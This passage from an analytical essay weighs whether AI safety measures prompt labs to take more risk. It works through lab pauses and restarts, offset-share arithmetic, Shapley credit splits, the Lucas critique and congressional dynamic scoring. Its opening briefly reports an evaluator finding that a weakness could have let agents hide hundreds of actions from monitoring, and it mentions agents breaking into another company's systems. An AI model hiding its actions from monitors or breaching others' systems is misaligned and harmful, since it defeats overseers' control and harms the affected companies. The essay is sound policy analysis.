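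OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the repairs work less well than OpenAI thinks, restarting was riskier than it believed.

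Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September was a different kind of restraint from the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product instead of a few weeks of training.

### What the pauses mean for the restraint objection

Risk compensation runs in reverse when a lab slows down because it learns that its systems are more dangerous than it thought. In Trammell's single-lab model, the same rule produces both the pause and the restart. The lab cuts capability when it finds that it has overestimated its safety, and raises capability again when a new safeguard makes up the shortfall in safety.

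So the pauses count against the 2024 objection that labs show no meaningful restraint and therefore have nothing to relax. The objection was stronger when it was made. In June 2025, OpenAI responded to its models approaching the High threshold for biology mainly with more testing and controls, but by the summer of 2026 it was stopping training runs.

But the restraint still looks modest. OpenAI's two general pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and neither stopped all of its research. Labs might also respond more strongly to bad news than to good news. A lab that stops training after its agents break into another company might not speed up as much when a safeguard quietly improves. When labs restarted, they returned to plans they already had, which is weaker evidence of an offset than if they had gone beyond those plans because they felt safer.

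The credit for a safeguard that ends a pause depends on how long the lab would have waited without it. In the earlier example, the risk is 10% if the lab goes ahead unprotected, 4% if it goes ahead with the safeguard and 1% if it waits. If these are risks over a year, each month counts equally, and the lab would have gone ahead unprotected after three months, then the average chance of going ahead unprotected, q, is 0.75. The safeguard therefore cuts risk by 9 × 0.75 − 3 = 3.75 percentage points. It increases risk only if the lab would have waited more than eight months.

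Nobody knows how long the labs would have waited without new safeguards, because they added safeguards before ending every pause in the table. They would have waited at least the two weeks and the 11 days observed. A shelved model is more informative if no new safeguard allows its release, because each month it stays unreleased raises that minimum.

The new safeguards also slow the labs down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing power, the company could do only 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) as much of that work. In Gan's model, where quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace, this would slow capability research by about 9% if all of it needed monitoring. The true figure must be lower, since much of the computing used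 for training doesn't need it. Anthropic moved people as well as computing power. According to Gizmodo, from early April it had around 150 product engineers working on security, reliability and privacy, ahead of other work "(including research) where necessary". This is nearly the opposite of crowding out, and it makes the offset smaller.

### Commerce, government, security and publicity

Labs have other reasons to release models or stop work. Anthropic promised the public a Mythos-class model one day after announcing plans to sell shares to the public. It may also have lacked the capacity to serve such a model to everyone in April. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $10 for Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. OpenAI needed to catch up with a competitor.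 Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative, and OpenAI claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models.

Risk compensation requires a commercial motive, because a lab that gained nothing from a release wouldn't respond to a safeguard by releasing. Commercial pressure would rule out an offset only if it were so strong that the lab would have released on the same day without the safeguard. That seems unlikely for Fable 5 and Astra. Both companies annoyed paying customers by blocking hacking requests in products they otherwise wanted everyone to use, which commercial motives alone don't explain very well.

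Government pressure clearly decided when Fable 5 went offline. It may also have influenced Astra's delay, although a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. An endogenous baseline includes both company and government decisions, so which of them held the model back hardly matters when measuring a past offset. The distinction does matter for predictions, because a different administration could respond differently to the same safeguard.

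Security is the most natural explanation for the pauses. Any company would switch off software that was breaking into other people's computers, even if it had never thought about human extinction. If security was the main reason, the pauses show that labs respond to dangers that could bring lawsuits or damage their own systems. Better containment would then lead them to train faster, while a safeguard against a slow loss of human control might not change their pace, because that risk wasn't holding them back.

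Publicity could also have played a part. Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its power, and pausing after an incident makes a company look responsible. But the independent developer Simon Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Publicity seems a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses in particular. The company says they caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though outsiders can't check this, and it could have got most of the good press by pausing less work.

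### How a study could estimate the offset share

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the offset share for AI labs. A study would need data on when each safeguard became ready, when each model came out and how capable it was, as well as a comparison group of labs that didn't get the safeguard.

It could track the gap between a lab's best internal model and the best one it offers the public. If safeguards make labs release more, the gap should narrow. In this invented example, the scores come from a general capability index:

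| | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with the new safeguard | 6 points | 2 points | −4 |
| Lab without it | 5 points | 4 points | −1 |

The gap narrowed by 4 points at the first lab, which had the safeguard, and by 1 point at the second lab, which had none, so the safeguard accounts for 3 of the first lab's 4 points. Researchers study seat-belt laws in much the same way.

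Converting 3 points of capability into an offset share requires an estimate of how quickly risk grows with capability. Suppose the model the lab would have offered without the safeguard carries a 10% risk, and adding the safeguard to that model cuts the risk to 4%. If each extra point of capability multiplies the risk by 1.12, the model the lab actually offers carries a risk of 4% × 1.12³, or 5.6%, and the offset share is 0.27. If each point multiplies the risk by 1.4, the risk is 11% and the offset share is 1.16. The same release data could therefore mean a small offset or a net rise in risk.

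Release dates are public, but safeguards are harder to date. Anthropic launched Fable 5's classifiers on 9 June, but it had been testing related safeguards since 16 April and planning around them since at least 7 April. A study that used only the launch date would miss anything the company did in anticipation.

Published capability scores aren't good enough either. Labs rarely give dated scores for models they haven't released. On the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, most of the scores for the public version, Fable 5.2, come from tests with the safeguards on, so they reflect both what the model can do and what Anthropic lets it do. For one cybersecurity test, each lab's score comes from a different set of tasks. Researchers would have to run the same tests on every model, with the safeguards on and off.

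Finding a comparison group is probably the worst problem. If a rival rushes out a model because Fable 5 is available, the rival's gap narrows too, and the study will underestimate how much the safeguard changed Anthropic's behaviour. Developers that let anyone download their models might be a better comparison for classifiers, because users can remove a classifier they run themselves. But those developers have different business models and may never have withheld much.

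A researcher could also compare fields within one company. Anthropic has separate safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and has opened access to different professionals at different times. On 6 October it introduced three levels of cyber access, with fewer blocks for qualified users. With the company and its competitors held constant, the researcher could check whether access in each field widened as that field's safeguards improved. This comparison would reveal little about whether safer deployment also led Anthropic to train a larger model.

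Any such study would cover only a handful of labs, each with a few major releases a year, so its estimate would be much less precise than the estimates for seat-belt laws, and even those do not rule out a partial offset.

Labs could help most by recording, before they test a safeguard, what they will release, when and to whom if it passes, and what they will do if it fails. The plan for failure is the baseline that outsiders otherwise have to guess. A lab might write a more cautious plan than it would follow, so outside evaluators would need to keep a copy and compare it with what the lab does if the safeguard fails.

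## Building the responses into an attribution model

Better data would narrow the range of plausible responses, but an analyst doesn't have to wait for it. Even a rough guess about how labs respond can go into an estimate, as long as readers can see the guess and how much depends on it. The work has eight steps:

1. List the actors whose behaviour could change, and what each one chooses. A lab chooses what to train, when to release it and how much safety work to do. Governments choose rules, and customers choose which lab to buy from.
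2. Write risk as a function of the measures and the choices. This is R(m, a) again, except that m now covers several measures and a covers several actors.
3. Specify how each choice depends on the measures and on what the other actors choose.
4. Solve for choices that are consistent with one another, so that nobody would want to change theirs after seeing everyone else's.
5. Take away one measure at a time and solve again. The change in risk is that measure's total effect, given the other measures.
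6. Work out the direct effect by adding the measure while holding every choice at its baseline value. The rest of the total effect is the response.
7. Divide the credit, if several measures are in place and someone needs a share for each.
8. Change the assumptions and repeat.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because a lab that gains almost nothing from a slight change of speed might still gain from a large one. If Gan's takeoff period lasts nine months instead of 18, he can still choose inputs that make 50% research pass a test of slight changes. But 50% is then worse than any nearby share, and a lab whose rivals choose it would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it can. For the results he reports, Gan searched numerically over the possible research shares to check that no lab had a better reply, though he notes that this doesn't rule out other solutions.

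Some models also have several consistent solutions, or none. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms facing the same hazard may race or pace. An analyst who finds two solutions should report both, because the credit due to a measure may depend on which one the industry is in.

### Summarising the response in one number

The simplest way to do step 3 is with an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Let h be the hazard per unit of activity (not the risk of holding back, as earlier), where activity could mean the number of releases or the number of people using a model. Suppose that activity is proportional to h^(−ε), so a 1% fall in h raises activity by about ε%. Suppose also that

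risk = h × activity^β

If β is 1, doubling activity doubles risk. If β is above 1, risk grows faster than activity, perhaps because the extra releases are the more dangerous ones. Substituting the formula for activity gives

risk ∝ h × h^(−βε) = h^(1 − βε)

If a safeguard halves h, with β = 1 and ε = 0.4, activity rises by 32% (a factor of 2^0.4). Risk falls to 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of its old level. That is a 34% cut, compared with 50% if activity had stayed constant, so the offset share is 1 − 34/50, or 0.32. The ε of 0.4 is only illustrative, but it isn't extreme, since the NASCAR figures correspond to values of about 0.19 and 0.35.

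The result depends as much on β as on ε:

| β, with ε = 0.4 | Change in risk when h halves | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 0 |
| 1 | −34% | 0.32 |
| 2 | −13% | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | +15% | 1.30 |

A safeguard does harm if βε is greater than 1, and nobody has measured β.

Even with a constant elasticity, the offset share changes with the size of the measure. With β = 1 and ε = 0.4, it is 0.39 if the safeguard cuts h by 10%, 0.32 if it halves h, and 0.17 if it cuts h by 90%. The logarithm of risk, however, always falls by 60% of its direct fall. An analyst applying a result from one measure to another should therefore probably use βε rather than the offset share.

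### Adding a lag and a rival

Suppose the lab takes 12 months to respond, and that risk without the safeguard would be 2% a year. Risks this small can simply be added up over two years:

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2% | 2% | 4% | – |
| Safeguard, no response | 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Safeguard, response after 12 months | 1% | 1.32% | 2.32% | 42% |
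| Safeguard, immediate response | 1.32% | 1.32% | 2.64% | 34% |

The lag halves the offset share over the two years, from 0.32 to 0.16. Over ten years the lag makes much less difference, since the safeguard cuts risk by 36%.

Now add a second, identical lab. Each lab still responds to its own hazard with an ε of 0.4, but it also raises its activity by 0.2% for every 1% that its rival does. If both labs get the safeguard, each starts by raising its activity 32%. Each then sees the other's increase and adds a bit more, and so on. Let g be the final rise in the logarithm of activity. The two choices are consistent when

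g = 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.2 × g

so g is 0.5 × ln 2. Activity rises by a factor of √2, or 41%, and risk falls by 29% instead of 34%. The two labs together behave like one lab with an ε of 0.5.

### A game, an elasticity or a few scenarios

An analyst could instead write down a full game, as Gan did, and derive the labs' responses from what they want. This takes far more assumptions, including what the prize is worth and how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it, but it can show that a response changes direction.

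Gan's results offer a way to test how much an elasticity would miss. In his game, a 25% higher safety yield (the rate at which safety research reduces the hazard) would cut risk from 75% to 63.0% with no response, and cuts it to 66.1% with one. Converted to cumulative hazards, those figures imply a βε of about 0.25. The table applies that number to other changes in the yield:

| Change in safety yield | Risk before | Risk with no response | Prediction from βε = 0.25 | Risk in Gan's game |
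|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to 1.5 times | 75.0% | 51.1% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| Baseline to 2 times | 75.0% | 31.6% | 41.0% | 44.0% |
| Three quarters to baseline | 89.1% | 81.4% | 83.5% | 75.0% |

For the larger improvements, the shortcut is off by only two or three points, much better than assuming no response. But in the last row it predicts that labs will speed up when they slow down, and a fixed baseline would have been more accurate. The analyst could not have foreseen this from the data for the other rows.

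Trammell's single lab would be even harder to summarise because its elasticity varies with S. When k is 1, the elasticity is S ÷ (S − 1), which is 2 at S = 2 and 1.5 at S = 3. It drops to zero once the lab reaches its capability ceiling.

The third option is to write out a few scenarios. Take the earlier safeguard that cuts a lab's risk from 10% to 4% if the lab doesn't respond:

| Scenario | Total effect | Weight |
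|---|---|---|
| The lab releases the model it had planned | 6 points | 50% |
| It releases a more capable model | 4 points | 40% |
| It releases a much more capable model | −2 points | 10% |

The weighted average is 4.4 points. Readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own, which is harder to do with a game that takes several pages to describe. The drawback is that this method doesn't ensure the scenarios are consistent. A scenario can easily have a lab racing to beat a rival that has no reason to race.

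For AI labs, a few scenarios seem like the right place to start. An elasticity makes sense when a measure is small and resembles one that somebody has studied. A game-theoretic model is worth the extra work when a measure changes what labs gain by beating each other, or when it sets a limit, since the elasticity formula can't represent a speed limit that labs haven't reached yet.

Bounding the responses is an option between modeling the full game and guessing. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, a 2020 paper, uses data on how players behaved before a policy change to derive upper and lower bounds on how they will behave after it. The analyst doesn't have to specify many details of the game, but the method needs many observed decisions and requires that the policy alter only factors that everyone can see. A handful of labs with a few major releases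 a year and mostly private safety work don't meet those conditions very well, though a range is still the right kind of answer to aim for.

### Why credit depends on the order

Even an analyst who knows every response exactly can't always say how much each measure achieved. Suppose the government caps research at 50% of each lab's computing power, and researchers also raise the safety yield by a quarter. Gan doesn't model this combination, but his figures are enough to work it out:

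- The higher yield alone cuts risk by 8.9 points, from 75.0% to 66.1%, because labs speed up to 61% research.
- The cap alone cuts risk by 0 points, because labs already choose 50%.
- Together they cut risk by 12.0 points, to 63.0%, assuming that labs stay at the cap. They would like to go faster, so the cap now holds them back.

The credit for each measure depends on which one the analyst adds first:

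| Order | Credit to the higher yield | Credit to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, then cap | 8.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Cap, then yield | 12.0 points | 0 points |
| Shapley average | 10.45 points | 1.55 points |

The Shapley average, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a measure's contribution averaged over every order in which the measures could be added. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022), which uses a version of it to explain changes in the output of computer systems, lists its attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, something irrelevant gets no credit, and two things that contribute equally get equal credit. The cap does nothing alone, but it isn't irrelevant, because it stops labs from using up part of the benefit of the higher yield.

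The two averages are a reasonable way to split credit for the 12.0 points between two parties who both want it, but they aren't predictions, because no choice in this example changes risk by 10.45 or 1.55 points. A funder deciding whether to pay for the research should use 8.9 points if there is no cap, and 12.0 if they know the cap is staying. A government thinking of repealing the cap after the yield has risen should expect risk to go up by 3.1 points, twice the cap's Shapley average. The averages also leave out what each measure costs, and they apply only to this cap. By Gan's figures, a cap at 10% research would cut risk by 23 points by itself.

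Credit can depend on the order in which measures are added even when no one responds to them. If two filters each stop half of all misuse, and the risk is 10%, whichever comes first removes 5 points and the other removes 2.5. A response can also change the sign of the credit. The lab discussed earlier has a policy of holding a dangerous model back until it has a safeguard. The safeguard's credit is 6 points if the analyst adds it before the policy and −3 if the policy comes first, with a Shapley average of 1.5. The policy's credit is 9 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, with an average of 4.5. The safeguard's average makes it look mildly useful, but it is either very useful or harmful, depending on whether the policy is already in place.

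The averages also depend on what counts as one measure. Suppose the 50% cap works only if there is both a law and an inspectorate. If the analyst treats these as separate measures, each gets 1.03 points and the research gets 9.93. The cap's total credit rises from 1.55 to 2.07 points only because it was listed as two items. People who want more credit for their part of a project therefore have a reason to argue about how the measures are divided.

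Long lists also take a lot of computation. An analyst has to solve the model for every combination of measures, so K measures require 2^K runs. A medical statistics paper, *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026), needs 128 runs for seven switches. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) bundles related changes and suggests what to do when some runs are missing.

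An analyst can apply the same averaging to actors instead of measures. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) isolates the part of an action's effect that comes through other agents' responses and divides it among the agents. For a safeguard, this could show how much of the offset comes from the lab that adopted it and how much from its rivals.

### How Gan divides the gap between racing and a common rule

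Gan faces the same problem when he asks why labs race. Two forces create the 69-point gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Labs compete for the commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

Removing the contest first, by awarding the prize at random, cuts risk to 12% and closes 91% of the gap. If each lab must first count all the hazard that its own research adds, risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

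The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. The externality multiplies the hurdle for another month of delay by 3 and the contest multiplies it by 11, raising it from 0.25 points under a common rule to 8.25 in a race. Either force alone supports very little research, 0.33% of computing power with only the externality and 3.1% with only the contest. The other 47 points or so come from the two forces acting together, so there is no clear way to divide them between the two.

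Gan also repeats the calculation assuming that full-speed development carries a 25% risk. The contest's share is then 69% or 20%, averaging 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause. When he varies the other inputs one at a time, the contest's average share never falls below one half. The conclusion that the contest matters most is therefore fairly robust to the other inputs, but it depends on the assumed risk from full-speed development, which is the input people disagree about most.

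Another reason not to rely on the 91% is that Gan fitted the contest to make the model produce 50% research, so the contest had to account for whatever discounting and the externality couldn't explain. He acknowledges this about a closely related share, the contest's part of the hurdle rather than of the risk. Analysts who fit one force to make a model match its target should expect that force to look important.

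### The Lucas critique

Economists argued about fixed baselines decades ago. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the standard way of predicting what a change in government policy would do. Forecasters estimated equations for spending, investment and wages from past data, then used the same equations to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas argued that a change in policy will change the equations, because they summarise people's decisions, and people's best decisions depend on the conditions they expect, including policy.

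Lucas thought short-term forecasts were good and getting better, but he argued that a model's success at forecasting under an old policy is no evidence that it can evaluate a new one. Similarly, someone who has predicted AI release dates very accurately for three years may have learned only how labs behave under the safeguards and rules of those years.

One of Lucas's examples shows how large the error can be. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise investment, assuming that firms expected it to last. But governments often offer such credits temporarily, and firms that know a credit will end hurry to invest while they can. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, this response increases the effect of switching the credit on to about 4.5 times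 what Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. He expected a more realistic model of delays to lower that figure somewhat.

A pause in AI development could raise a similar problem. If labs expect a ban on new releases to last six months, they might keep training and release everything when it ends. They would have no reason to do that under a permanent ban, so an elasticity estimated from one kind of ban could be badly wrong for the other.

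Lucas concluded that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only if those people understand it. If a government changes course without warning or pattern, nobody can say how people will adapt. This is a good argument for modelling announced rules, such as a standing requirement for safeguards, and for making only modest claims about responses to one-off interventions, such as the order that took Fable 5 offline.

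*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* answers him constructively by keeping existing forecasting models but letting people's expectations change with the policy. An AI analyst could likewise keep a published risk forecast and replace only the part that describes what labs do.

The critique still partly applies to a full game. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument that it applies to Lucas's own approach, and proposes modelling the policymakers' choices too. Governments are more likely to adopt AI safety measures after an incident, when labs may already be slowing down. An analyst who treats the measure's timing as random could credit it with the slowdown.

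### Static and dynamic estimates of tax bills

The US Congress has had to turn this argument into a standard procedure for estimating what bills will cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Joint Committee on Taxation produce the estimates. Their ordinary estimates, often called static, include some responses to a bill. Gullo's *Dynamic Analysis at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office* gives the example of people becoming more likely to claim a benefit. The ordinary estimates leave out any change in the size of the whole economy, while a dynamic estimate adds that change and its effect on the budget. Neither kind uses a completely fixed baseline, and it would help if AI risk estimates were as clear about which responses they include.

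Two large tax bills show that the missing part can go either way:

| | 2017 tax act | 2025 reconciliation act |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the budget from faster growth | $451 billion | $280 billion |
| Extra interest on federal debt | $66 billion | $405 billion |
| Net effect of the feedback on the deficit | $385 billion lower | $125 billion higher |

The 2017 figures come from the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017). Its estimate before feedback was a loss of $1,456 billion over ten years, so the feedback cancelled about a quarter of the cost. For 2025, AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* gives the two parts of CBO's feedback estimate, and CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* gives the net figure. That net feedback made a bill costing about $4.1 trillion slightly more expensive, so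 applying the one-quarter offset from 2017 would have got the sign wrong. The 2025 net figure also combines two opposing effects, each more than twice its size, which is a good reason to list helpful and harmful responses separately.

The committee averaged three models for the 2017 bill, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, rather than trust any single one. The models differ in how far ahead they assume people look, from expecting today's conditions to last forever to foreseeing everything. AI analysts also have to choose how far ahead to assume labs look, and could likewise average over models that make different assumptions.

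CBO (2026) separates a policy's first-round effect on spending from the indirect effects that follow, much as one could separate two labs' responses to a safeguard from their later responses to each other. Its central estimate is that an extra $1 of demand raises output by $1.15 over a year, with a range of $0.38 to $1.90. Over two years, the central estimate falls to $0.50. CBO also expects larger indirect effects when interest rates are near zero, since the Federal Reserve then has less room to react. Economists have decades of data on these effects, and CBO's high estimate is still five times its low one, so we shouldn't expect a precise estimate for AI labs.

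*Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget* reports that opponents of dynamic estimates consider the feedback too uncertain to rely on, while supporters say that leaving it out biases Congress against bills meant to encourage growth. CBO argues that when the feedback is important, trying to account for it may make an estimate more likely to be accurate. That seems right, since leaving the feedback out amounts to setting it to zero. But the opponents have a point about comparing bills. If every analyst assumes a different response, readers can't tell whether one measure looks better because it works better or because its analyst was more optimistic about labs.

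The Tax Policy Center's *What Are Dynamic Scoring and Dynamic Analysis* explains that the agencies prepare the conventional estimate first and then add the feedback to it. This is a sensible compromise, and an AI analyst can do the same by publishing the direct effect, then the response, then the total.

### When everyone gets the treatment

A controlled trial compares people who get a treatment with people who don't. This works badly if the treatment also affects the second group. Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with only 40 vacancies, and a charity coaches half of them. If 25 of the coached people and 15 of the others find jobs, coaching seems to raise the chance of getting a job from 30% to 50%. But if the charity coaches everyone, there are still only 40 jobs, so the true effect on employment is zero.

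In its budget work, CBO assumes that when unemployment is high, people whom a policy brings into the labour force will probably either fail to find work or displace someone else. When unemployment is low, it counts them in full. So the same trial result could be nearly right when unemployment is low and almost worthless when it is high.

With AI labs, the error can go in the other direction. If only one of the two labs that respond to each other adopts the safeguard, its activity rises by 33%, and its rival's rises by 6% in response. A researcher who compares the two labs will conclude that the safeguard raises activity by about 26%, but if both labs adopt it, activity rises by 41%. The comparison subtracts the rival's reaction, which is part of what the researcher needs to measure.

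A trial would normally account for these responses by treating whole towns and comparing them with untreated towns. There is only one frontier AI industry, so the analyst has to separately estimate how labs react to each other and add that estimate to the model.

### Common errors

An analyst can mistakenly count a response twice. Suppose an analyst finds from field data that a safeguard cut risk by 34%. That figure already includes the lab's response. If the analyst mistakes it for the direct effect and reduces it by 32% to account for the response, the safeguard gets credit for only a 23% cut. Similarly, an elasticity estimated from industry-wide data already includes racing, so adding a separate allowance for racing counts it twice.

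Using one offset share for every measure can misstate a measure's effect. If an analyst took the 26% offset that Gan's model gives for a higher safety yield and applied it to one lab slowing almost to a stop, the estimate would be about 10 points instead of 18.

**Ignoring responses that help.** Analysts who look for risk compensation tend to find only that, and miss responses that add to a measure's benefit. If a measure is equally likely to have an offset share of 0.3 or −0.3, the average is 0. An analyst who treats negative values as zero will get 0.15 instead, and will repeat the error for every measure on the list.

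With a direct effect of 6 points, an offset share of 0.18 to 0.34 gives a total effect of 4.0 to 4.9 points. Those shares come from racing drivers, and the estimate for Formula One would reduce the total effect to zero. Because the evidence supports only a range, it would be more honest to report the whole range and say which part seems most likely than to report 4.4 points, and much more honest than to report a Shapley average to two decimal places.
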